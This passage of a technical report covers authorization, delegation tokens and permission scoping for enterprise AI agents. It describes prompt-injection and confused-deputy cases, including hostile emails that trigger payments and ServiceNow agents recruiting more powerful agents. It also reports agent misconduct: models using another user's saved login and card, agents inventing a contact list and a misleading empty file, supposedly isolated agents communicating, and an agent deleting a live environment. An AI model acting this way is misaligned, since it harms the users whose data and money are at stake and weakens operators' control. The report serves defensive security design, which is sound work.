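  "issued_at": "10:00",
  "expires": "10:05",
  "agent_id": "investigation-agent",
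  "act_chain": ["user1", "oncall-agent", "investigation-agent"]
}
```

The token's "audience" is its destination, in this case the gateway, so a database would reject a stolen copy. The service signs each token, so an agent can't add or remove a name without invalidating the signature. After verifying the token, the gateway can check both the engineer's and the agents' permissions before it forwards the request.

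The registry check stops a program from claiming to be another team's agent. It doesn't prove that an agent is behaving as its owners intended, and it can't by itself distinguish between two agents that share a workload.

A faulty or compromised agent could also mix up its users. Suppose the Investigation Agent is helping two engineers at once, and a bug attaches the first engineer's incoming token to the second engineer's request. The token would be valid, the workload genuine and the agent registered, so the token service would issue a new token naming the wrong engineer. Short expiry times limit how long such a mix-up could last, but the agent's own software still has to keep its users apart, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

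### The delay that checking adds

All these exchanges take time. Uber reports a 99th-percentile latency consistently below 40 milliseconds, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 token requests finish within that time. If a task involves 30 hops and each exchange takes 40 milliseconds, the total is:

30 × 40 ms = 1,200 ms, or 1.2 seconds

This is a rough ceiling because up to one request in a hundred can take longer. If the exchanges are independent and exactly 1% are slower, a 30-hop task has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of including at least one slow exchange.

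Most tasks should have much shorter delays. Mathew and colleagues' chart for 30 March to 2 April shows 99th-percentile latency mostly below 10 milliseconds per exchange. At that level, 30 exchanges would usually take less than 0.3 seconds. A single call to an AI model can take longer, so delay is a weak reason to pass one long-lived credential from agent to agent.

### What the token exchange standard requires

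Uber adapted its method from *RFC 8693*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that defines token exchange. A program sends a token that represents the person it is working for, and may also send one that represents itself. It receives a new token for the next service it needs to call, which may have narrower permissions.

The standard supports both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the person. Under delegation, it also identifies the program acting for that person, in a field called "act". Earlier programs appear in further "act" fields nested inside the first. In this format, the last token in Uber's example would contain:

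```json
{
  "sub": "user1",
  "aud": "mcp-gateway",
  "act": {
    "sub": "investigation-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "oncall-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The engineer is the subject, meaning the request uses the engineer's authority. The Investigation Agent is the current actor, and the Oncall Agent is a prior actor.

A service that receives the token must decide access using only the top-level fields and the current actor; prior actors are "informational only". The gateway could therefore consider the engineer and the Investigation Agent, but could not refuse the request on the grounds that the Oncall Agent lacks permission. Jones and colleagues don't give a reason for the rule. One advantage is that a service needs to understand only two identities, however many programs acted earlier.

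Uber departs from the standard's rule, according to Mathew and colleagues, with policies that can consider the whole chain. This helps when an agent without permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. Under the standard, the receiving service would ignore the first agent, so a confused deputy attack could succeed.

A company might get the same protection while following the standard. The rule applies to the service that receives a token, so the token service could check the earlier agents' permissions before issuing one. If the Oncall Agent is not allowed to read payment logs, the token service could leave them out of the new token's scope. The gateway would then have to check only the scope, the engineer and the current agent.

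Red Hat's format is further from the standard because it puts the agent in the subject field and the person in the actor field. With one agent, a service that follows the standard would still receive both names, but in the wrong roles. If a second agent is involved, the person becomes a prior actor, and the service would have to ignore the person's permissions. Red Hat's policy engine checks every person and agent in the chain, so the problem would appear only when a request reached a service that follows the standard.

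The standard also leaves revocation to each company. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the engineer's login does not automatically cancel tokens that agents have already obtained. Uber's tokens expire quickly, so any left over work for only minutes. Token lifetimes can vary widely, and in the standard's own examples one token lasts 60 seconds and another lasts an hour.

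Engineers are still working out common rules for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent delegated actors across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and verify a chain of actors, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see. Both are individual proposals, and the IETF has not agreed on either.

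Uber follows another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). An IETF working group has adopted it, and a new version under the group's own name replaced it in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. Until the rules settle, a company that buys agents from several vendors may have to translate between different chains.

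### A true identity with the wrong purpose

An agent can take an action nobody wanted even when every name in the actor chain is correct. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary, and the payment tool receives a valid credential.

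The chain would correctly list the user, the first agent and the finance agent, but not the author of the email. The intersection might not help either, because a user who handles invoices may well have permission to pay them. Permit adds that a five-minute token can still authorise the wrong action before it expires.

One response is to check the details of each action as well as the caller. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent may use, but none automatically checks whether the values in a call are authorised. If an agent is allowed to update a merchant's payout account, the default software accepts an attacker's account number as long as it has the right format.

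Mellafe Zuvic tested a control that checks the payout account against a list that people approved beforehand. It blocked the attacker's account no matter who appeared to be asking. The list has to come from outside the model, because hostile text that can change the account number could otherwise change the list too. The control works well for payout accounts, which rarely change, but is less useful for an agent that writes to new customers every day.

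*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses Hardy's capabilities and ties each one to the purpose of a task. The capability would limit where an agent can send data and whether it can pass its authority to another agent. In the invoice example, the user's request would produce a capability for reading invoices and writing a summary, and the finance agent could not use it to make a payment. The company still needs a way to turn the user's request into the right capability, and how narrow it can make that capability is a separate problem.

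### Agents that run when nobody is there

Combining a user's authority with an agent's requires a user, but many useful agents start on a schedule or after an alert. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request without a user behind it. This is safe, but it would prevent an agent from summarising the night's incidents before anyone arrives at work.

Token exchange partly solves the problem of continuing a task under a person's authority when that person is no longer present. The token service may issue a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access, but this also creates a longer-lasting credential for someone to steal. Surapani and colleagues warn that a token may remain valid after the work is finished or after the user has changed the instructions.

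Cloudflare lets employees run agents on a schedule and makes each agent's owner responsible for its output. When the owner leaves, their manager takes over that responsibility. If an agent also had the same access as its owner, this handover could expand its access. An agent that prepares a report from support tickets might gain the manager's access to staff reviews, although its job had not changed.

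For scheduled work, it is probably better to give the agent its own identity, with a named person responsible for it and permissions that cover only the scheduled job. The owner's access can still set the maximum for those permissions when someone sets up or changes the agent. The company should also control who can read the results. If the agent posts confidential data in a channel that everyone can see, it gives readers access they did not have, even though none of them asked it to do anything.

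### Agents that skip the standard client

Uber's chain is complete only if every agent requests its tokens correctly. Mathew and colleagues describe a standard client, shared code that requests the tokens and passes the chain from one agent to the next. However, teams with older agents have had to move to it gradually.

Until a team makes the change, its agent may pass along requests without the engineer's name. The gateway could reject these requests, which would break agents that people rely on, or accept them, which would leave a way around the new checks. A company could start by rejecting them only for its most sensitive systems, and give teams a deadline before it rejects them everywhere.

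Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a way to take token exchange out of the agent's code. A companion program intercepts each request and exchanges the token before the request reaches the service that runs the agents, so developers can't forget this step or write an agent that skips it. This approach has less evidence behind it than Uber's, because Red Hat presents it as a demonstration, not a supported product, while thousands of Uber's agents use its system.

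This is consistent with Uber's finding that a proxy alone was not enough. A program outside the agent can reliably attach a user's identity to a request as it arrives. But when an agent handling several requests makes a new call, the information about which request led to that call may exist only in the agent's own software.

Neither method covers agents that the company doesn't know about. An employee can connect a personal script to a company system with a shared key, and the system will have only the key to identify it by. Surapani and colleagues propose making registration easier than connecting without it, as DoorDash does with its gateway, but the company also has to retire the old shared keys, or unregistered agents can keep using them.

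Many outside services don't accept a token that names both a user and an agent. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) proposes a credential gateway that checks the combined permissions and then issues a short-lived credential in the form each service accepts. DoorDash's gateway uses a shared token for some vendors, so the vendor may see only DoorDash's account. In that case, the gateway is the last place where the company can compare the user's permissions with the agent's, and a call that bypasses it is limited only by the shared account's permissions.

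## How narrowly permissions can be drawn

Strict least privilege would mean changing a person's or program's access with every task. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder formalised the principle in 1975, but companies settled for granting access by role. An accountant gets whatever accountants might need and keeps it all year, because adjusting access before each task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions in milliseconds.

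A company can't rely on an agent's own model to limit how it uses its privileges. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites research that found models often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks got four older models, including GPT-5, to misuse their privileges 79% or 91% of the time on average, depending on how the agent planned its work.

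### Five places to set a limit

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to refund the person who sent money last week. The tool and parameter rows below follow this example, and the other rows extend it.

| Where the limit applies | What the platform allows | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole system** | Everything the payment system offers | Change account details or pay anyone |
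| **Single tool** | Listing transactions and sending money | Send any amount to anyone |
| **Single parameter** | Sending money only to someone who paid last week, and only the amount they paid | Refund the wrong payer |
| **Single task** | The two tools, but only during this request | Misuse them before the request ends |
| **Forbidden combination** | No outside email once the agent has read the transactions | Misuse either permission alone |

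A platform can use several of these limits at once. The parameter limit is harder to write than it looks, because nobody knows the right recipient until the agent has read the transaction list, so the rule has to refer to the results of earlier calls. Sapien, a system built mainly at Google, does this with a policy that lists the permitted sequences of calls and the conditions on each one.

An engineer can write the rules once for an agent that only handles refunds. A general-purpose assistant on a shared platform is harder to limit, because it needs the payment tool for a refund but should not have it while summarising emails from strangers. Ordinary token scopes don't distinguish between these tasks. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task concerns or expire when the task is done.

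### The permission rule

The previous section's intersection of user and agent permissions needs two more terms:

**effective permissions = (user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs) − forbidden combinations**

Each permission in a forbidden pair is acceptable alone, so the last term is not ordinary subtraction. The platform has to choose which one to remove, and removing the one that can send data out is usually safer.

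*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) requires every user to have at least one permission that the user's agent lacks, so that only a person can take some actions, such as dismissing an employee.

Suppose a company has three agents and nine permissions:

- The incident agent reads server logs, reads tickets, creates tickets and posts to chat.
- The refund agent reads tickets, reads payments, issues refunds and emails customers.
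- The reporting agent reads payments, queries the customer database and creates documents.

To save time, the platform team runs all three agents under one service account that holds all nine permissions. The incident agent has to summarise an outage, which needs only logs and tickets. The refund agent has to correct a double charge, which needs tickets, payments and refunds. The reporting agent has to total last month's payments in a document. The table shows how many permissions each agent holds but does not need for its task.

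| Agent | Needed for the task | Unneeded, shared account | Unneeded, agent's own permissions | Unneeded, task permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 |
| **Refund** | 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 |
| **Reporting** | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 7 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Separate accounts remove 16 of the 20 unneeded permissions without anyone having to predict what a task will require. They also remove the dangerous combination of being able to query the customer database and email people outside the company. The shared account gives all three agents both permissions, although no agent's job includes both.

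The user's permissions can narrow the agent's permissions further. If the person asking for the payments report isn't allowed to see payments, the reporting agent loses that permission too, and the task should fail.

### Google's default permissions

A shared account with broad permissions can also be a cloud provider's default. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems. By default, an agent there ran under a "service agent", an identity that Google creates and manages. The researchers deployed a malicious agent, extracted this identity's credentials and used them to read all the data in the customer project's storage buckets. The default permissions allowed this whether or not an agent's job involved stored files.

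The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own restricted software images. Their scopes covered services such as Gmail and Drive, but the identity lacked the separate permissions needed to read anything there.

The security company XM Cyber had reported a related problem in January in *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026). Someone with permission to update an agent, but not to read the project's storage, could gain that access by taking over the same identity. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain how the service uses these accounts and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions an agent needs. It also confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images.

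Both demonstrations depended on being able to put code into an agent, which a hostile email alone does not allow. But many people can deploy agents on a shared platform, and with this default any of them could gain access to all of the project's stored data.

Google now also offers and recommends a separate identity for each agent, which starts with few permissions. But Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still lists the shared service agent as the default, so a team that keeps the default gives its agents broader access.

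### Predicting what a task needs

The zeros in the worked example depend on the platform knowing exactly what each task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, built a set of tasks to test whether software can work this out. A language model that had not seen the list of permissions wrote 600 requests from employees in six departments of a fictional software company. In a second pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed from the list of 15, which included reading the database and sending external email.

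One reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests and then resolved the disagreements with the model. Against the corrected labels, the model chose exactly the right set of permissions for 85% of the requests. It granted unneeded permissions at a rate of 0.2% and withheld needed ones at a rate of 4.4%. These figures measure the quality of the labels, not how well a working access system would perform. The reviewer attributed 10 of the 20 disagreements to human error and 8 to the model, so even an expert reading carefully can misjudge what a short request requires.

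The exercise also exposed mistakes in the role limits. At first, 46 requests needed something that their department's role did not allow. Most were for plausible work that had been mistakenly left out of the roles, such as engineers reading external email. After corrections to the roles and the company policy, only three such requests remained.

Noyan's proposed system has three layers. A fixed role sets the maximum permissions for each department, a classifier predicts which ones a task needs, and a short list of rules breaks up forbidden pairs of permissions. In the follow-up study, Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests, then tested both it and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100. Haiku was given only six examples.

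| Share of test tasks | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Got at least one unneeded permission** | 23% | 42% |
| **Lacked at least one needed permission** | 21% | 11% |

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

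Noyan scored the risk of each of the 15 permissions from one to three points, for a total of 31. Compared with giving every agent all the permissions, department roles alone removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. This left about 4.9 points per task, and only about half a point came from permissions the task did not need.

The 84.4% includes the removal of permissions that tasks required, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. At the setting that produced this figure, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The department roles were also very broad, with Engineering's covering 26 of the 31 points. A role drawn up for one agent, like those in the worked example, would leave the classifier less to remove.

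The rules against forbidden pairs had no effect when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the permissions of three departments by 12% to 14% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They took away web access from agents that could also read the database or uploaded files, even when the task used only the web. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair.

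A platform could instead wait until an agent uses one permission and then refuse the other. Sierra's gateway does something similar when it stops an agent that has read one customer's sensitive data from reading another's. Noyan expects that waiting would avoid nearly all the false blocks but has not tested it.

### What synthetic tasks leave out

All 600 requests were legitimate, so the study measures how many permissions the system removes but not how many attacks it stops. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant more permissions.

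Invented requests are also more explicit about their purpose than real ones usually are. A real employee might write "same as last month, please", which contains almost no information the classifier can use. The training and test requests came from the same six departments, so the results don't measure how well the classifier would handle requests from a new department.

On longer tasks, the permissions an agent needs can change. An agent that starts by reading a bug report may then need the source code and somewhere to run it. Noyan's classifier reads only the first request, so it must either withhold permissions the agent may need later or grant them before anyone knows whether they'll be needed.

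For tasks that recur often, a company could find the required permissions by experiment. *PRISM* (2026) describes an operations assistant with 47 tools. One of its frequent jobs was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that read cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs, because the agent could read copies of the logs another way. A company that based permissions on usage records would have kept the command line, a dangerous tool that the job didn't need.

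### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Tiffany and colleagues ran a controlled test, which Noyan's study lacks. Before each task, a language model read the user's request and the tool documentation, then wrote either a list of permitted tools or a full Sapien policy with limits on parameters and sequences. The model had no access to emails or web pages at that stage, so hostile text in them could not influence the initial rules.

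The researchers then assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and looked for any permitted series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The results therefore don't depend on how well the agent's model resists prompt injection. They used two existing task sets, AgentDojo (97 mostly short tasks) and Toolathlon (108 longer ones).

| | No policy | List of tools for each task | Sapien policy |
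|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks blocked, short tasks** | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| **Attacks blocked, long tasks** | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| **Extra failures in 97 short tasks** | n/a | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| **Average time for a long task** | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

The ranges cover four models, but the figures for long tasks come only from Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a smaller set of long tasks run with all four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs under Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy.

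On short tasks, a plain list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. It does much worse on long tasks, partly because the researchers designed those attacks to use tools that the task required. One attack goal was to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that summary, so no list of tools can prevent the change. Even Sapien has trouble with such cases. Of the attacks it failed to block on long tasks, 84% depended on the meaning of text, which a fixed rule can't judge.

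Tasks failed under Sapien mostly because the model that wrote the policy had guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. In one case it wrote "London Luxury Hotel" into the policy, but the database had "London Luxury". On long tasks, agents found a permitted alternative within one retry for 84% of blocked calls. On short tasks, they followed only 31% of blocked calls with a permitted one, because the blocked call was often the only way to do the job.

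Other systems' security controls have interfered more with legitimate work. *APPA* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 720 attempts, but its agents completed only 64% to 77% of tasks. With looser controls, agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

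Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate tasks because the rules are tighter than they need to be. *AGENTCAP* (2026) compares its method with Progent, whose generated policies often accepted only the values that a model had anticipated. With no attack under way, agents completed 68% of tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap, which accepts an unexpected value if trusted information supports it. In *SkillScope* (2026), agents completed 144 of 249 legitimate tasks under one way of restricting their skills and all 249 under another. The level of detail in a company's permissions is therefore not enough to predict how many legitimate tasks they will block.

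### Simple roles or permissions for each task

The best argument for stable roles is that people can understand them. A product team can read a list of eight permissions, notice that one is wrong and predict what its agent will be able to do. If a model writes new permissions for each request, an agent may complete a task one day and fail at it the next because someone phrased the request differently.

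Noyan's classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks. At that rate, a platform running 1,000 agent tasks a day would have 210 that stop or need help. Teams will ask for broader permissions to avoid the errors, or build their agents elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance "drives agent creation underground", where the company has no limits on what agents can do.

Finer rules also depend on more labels. In an early test of Mouzouni's system, connectors had labelled documents with the wrong roles, so a sales agent received HR and finance content in most queries even though every permission check passed. The test used only eight invented documents, but a real company has far more labels that could be wrong.

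Roles tend to grow. A team adds a permission for an unusual job and forgets to remove it, or a tool server adds a function that nobody approved for the agent. A simple role can also be far too broad, as AWS found when Kiro deleted a live environment. All of a role's permissions also remain available to an attacker during tasks that don't need them.

Companies can combine the two approaches. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests granting common permissions, such as logging and model access, to all agents in a project, and sensitive ones, such as data access, to individual agents. This brings a company to the second stage of the worked example, with 16 of the 20 unneeded permissions removed. Stripe's small default sets of tools serve a similar purpose.

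The evidence supports drawing a few permissions more narrowly. Tiffany and colleagues' results on long tasks suggest that the most valuable additions are limits on the parameters of tools that an agent needs but could badly misuse, such as the recipient of a payment. Engineers can write many of these limits by hand. Noyan got a similar result by basing decisions about external email on a fixed list of approved uses, which reduced both kinds of error. Permissions that change with each task are most useful for general-purpose agents, whose roles would otherwise have to cover nearly everything.

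A company can measure how much legitimate work narrower permissions would block before it enforces them. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, agents keep their ordinary roles while the system records each call that the narrower permissions would have refused. After a few weeks, the product team can review those calls and see how many were legitimate. This tests the permissions on real requests from the company's employees instead of invented ones.

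## Whether one agent's fault spreads to other teams

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with its own tools, but its mistakes can still reach other teams through anything their agents also use. Salesforce's teams had this problem with computing power, and LiteLLM's users had it with a shared gateway. Mistakes can also spread through text, because agents act on what they read, remember or receive from one another.

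| Route | How a fault crosses to another team | What contains it in a single-application deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared search** | A search returns another team's confidential document | The search covers only documents that the application's users may read |
| **Shared memory** | A note from one team's work changes an answer for another | The memory holds one application's notes, which its team can inspect and clear |
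| **Agents that can call one another** | A misled agent gets a more powerful one to act | The agent has only its own tools and no other team's agent to call |
| **Shared files and packages** | An agent relies on a false file or installs a bad package | The agent has its own storage, and its team chooses package versions |
| **Common models, instructions and tool descriptions** | One mistake makes many agents fail in the same way | Only one application fails, and its team can undo the change |

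The last column assumes that all of the application's users are allowed to see the same data. If users have different access rights, an agent can leak one user's data to another even when it doesn't run on a shared platform.

### Shared search

Many company agents answer questions by searching a store of documents and adding the best matches to the model's input. The search ranks documents by how well they match the question, not by whether the person asking is allowed to read them. If finance and engineering share a store, an engineer's question about next year's budget may bring back finance's confidential draft.

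In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) of Red Hat measured how often this happens in OGX, the open-source framework that their paper presents. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each 100 invented documents, with some overlap in topics. They then ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant looked for another tenant's documents.

Without access checks, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the checks were on. The server compared the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those attached to the documents, and withheld any documents that did not match. The checks also stopped all 90 of the researchers' prompt injection attempts, because the model could not reveal documents it had never received.

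The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 to confirm the user's identity, about 5 to find the tenant's store, and less than 1 to apply the policy. A full reply took three to seven seconds, so the checks accounted for less than 1% of that time.

Running the agent's main loop on the server added far more delay, about three seconds per reply in Arceo and Narsing's tests. They recommend it because, although the checks worked equally well with the loop on the user's side, a compromised program there could have called an unchecked version of the search. A company could probably avoid most of that delay by making the checked search the only one that agents can reach.

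Where the check happens also affects what users find. Some databases pick the best matches from all tenants' documents and then remove the forbidden ones, which may leave almost nothing. In a separate test of this method, searches found all the right passages in a store of 100, but only 10% of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but an agent might wrongly tell its user that a document doesn't exist. Databases that apply the access rule during the search avoid this problem.

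The zero leakage rate depends on correct document labels, which Mouzouni's early test lacked. Giving each team its own search system and models would make wrong labels less dangerous, but forty teams with three models each would need 120 model installations, compared with three on a shared platform.

### Shared memory

An agent's memory is harder to divide than a document store, because the agent adds to it constantly and may not record who should see each note. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), from the company Caura.ai and Ben-Gurion University, tested a live memory service called MemClaw in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built both the service and the software used to test it.

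MemClaw separates data by tenant, and then by "fleet", a group of cooperating agents within a tenant. A company that used it for an internal platform would probably be one tenant with a fleet for each team, so the boundary between fleets would separate the teams' data.

The researchers tested that boundary in two ways, both inside a single tenant. In the first test, an agent stored 40 facts meant for its own fleet, and two agents outside the fleet searched for each one. None of these 80 searches returned the fact the agent was looking for. Three agents inside the fleet found the facts in 117 of 120 attempts, so the search was working.

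The second test used four fleets of six agents. In each fleet, one agent stored a secret for the whole fleet and another for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, for a total of 192 searches. The agents had a right to the secret in 28 of them. The service should have withheld it in the other 164, but returned it in 72 of those (44%).

| Test of the boundary between fleets | Forbidden items returned |
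|---|---|
| **Searching for another fleet's facts** | 0 of 80 |
| **Searching for secrets, including those of single agents** | 72 of 164 |
| **Fetching another fleet's item by its ID, after a repair** | 0 of 36 |

Chance can't explain the difference between the two results. If each search had a 44% chance of leaking, the probability of 80 in a row without a leak would be practically zero. Unlike the first test, the second included secrets meant for one agent, but Margalit and colleagues don't show whether this mattered or otherwise explain the difference.

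MemClaw's design explains why the boundary between fleets is weaker than the one between tenants. The service checks the tenant on every request, whichever route it takes. Margalit and colleagues expect this to block all access between tenants, but could not test it because they had only one tenant. The service checked the fleet less consistently. In a search, the fleet was a filter sent with the query, and the service combined that filter with a ranking by similarity of meaning.

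The researchers also ran the 164 searches with a key that was valid for the whole tenant, and did not repeat them with restricted keys. The 44% therefore shows that the filter was unreliable, but not whether an agent with its own restricted key could have found the secrets.

They did use restricted keys to test a second route, in which an agent fetches an item by its ID number. The server correctly identified the calling agent but checked only the tenant, so an agent meant to be confined to its own fleet could read another fleet's item. The operators fixed this within a day, but the paper reports no fix for the search leak. A platform team that tests one route into a shared memory can't assume that the others apply the same rules.

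### When a shared note does harm

A note saved by an agent can cause errors for another team even if nothing in it is confidential. Suppose an analyst tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves that definition. When someone on another team asks for last year's patient count, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the analyst's definition and gives a wrong number with no warning.

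Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested notes of this kind in two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. One user's harmless notes changed the results of 57% to 71% of later users' runs, so a shared memory can spread mistakes even when no one attacks it. The figures don't estimate how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose notes likely to cause errors and used GPT-4o, an old model.

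The researchers also had a model remove personal rules from each note before saving it. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. Notes there could include program code, which can preserve a rule even after the model has cleaned up the surrounding text.

Exposing passwords in a shared memory does not always lead to misuse. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one memory held 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent's search returned someone else's login, but agents almost never used one. In the main tests, DeepSeek's model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

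The danger was much greater when the memory contained only one login for an app, and that login belonged to someone else but was worded as the current user's own. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card. The run passed the benchmark's official check, which tested only whether the task was done.

Labeling each note with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. But when the memory contained only correct logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the labels than without them. Much of the misuse also returned when a label named the wrong owner, so the platform should take the name from its login system, not from the model. So and colleagues treat these labels as a second layer behind access control. In their tests, only giving each user a separate memory removed the exposure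 entirely.

A separate memory for each user also prevents useful sharing. If one engineer's agent learns how to restart a stuck test server, every other engineer's agent has to learn it separately. A company could keep memories separate by default and let people add useful notes to a shared collection after checking them.

### Agents that can call one another

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its agents can find one another and pass on tasks. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that, by default, agents published to the same channel joined the same team and were discoverable. A less powerful agent that read an attacker's instructions could therefore get a more powerful one to read or change records that the attacker couldn't access. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on.

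According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, and its report describes its own tests, not an attack on a customer. But an intended feature can still have an unsafe default, and The Hacker News quotes AppOmni's Aaron Costello as saying these settings are "easy to overlook".

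AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small groups, each with only the agents that one task requires. Splitting the earlier example's forty agents into ten groups of four would cut the number of pairs of caller and possible deputy from 1,560 to 120 (10 × 4 × 3). AppOmni also recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools, which would still protect the records if an attacker misled an agent inside a group.

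Ordinary errors can spread the same way. A mistake by an agent working alone produces one wrong output, but if that output goes to another agent, the second agent may treat it as fact and build on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, even though they included the critic.

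The report's main remedy is a fixed form for handing over work. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If a form had required a departure airport and a cabin class, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in. A form does not help when an agent enters a plausible but wrong value, so the platform also needs to compare the final result with the original request.

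Stopping the agent that made the mistake may not be enough, because any agents it started can keep running. The platform needs to pass the shutdown on to them and set a time limit that stops any that miss the signal.

### Shared files and packages

Agents can pick up one another's mistakes from a shared folder, even if they never call one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies work together. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, a Claude agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list.

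Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and each lost more than eight hours of work. A label showing who created the file and from what source would have made the mistake easier to spot. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake.

Agents in separate sandboxes may have more contact than their operators intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through shared infrastructure.

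A shared package store can spread a fault even if the agents that use it never communicate. If one team's agent approves a bad release for the store, other teams' agents may install it as a trusted component, much as companies installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Separate sandboxes give little protection when they all load the same package. A store can limit the damage by restricting each new release to the team that requested it until someone has checked it.

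### Common models, instructions and tool descriptions

Two unconnected agents can still fail together if they share parts. Uber's agents, for instance, run reusable skills more than 30,000 times a day. If a skill that accounts for 1% of those runs contained a wrong step, agents would repeat the mistake about 300 times a day, possibly for many teams.

Agents that use the same model also tend to make the same errors, though less visibly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This matters most when a company uses one agent to check another.

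Suppose two agents each get 10% of answers wrong, and the platform accepts an answer when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. At the 60% rate of agreement when both are wrong, the platform would accept 6 wrong answers. If the second agent instead failed on half of the tasks that the first gets wrong, both would be wrong in 50 tasks. The platform would then accept 30 wrong answers, five times as many, even though each agent's error rate was still 10%.

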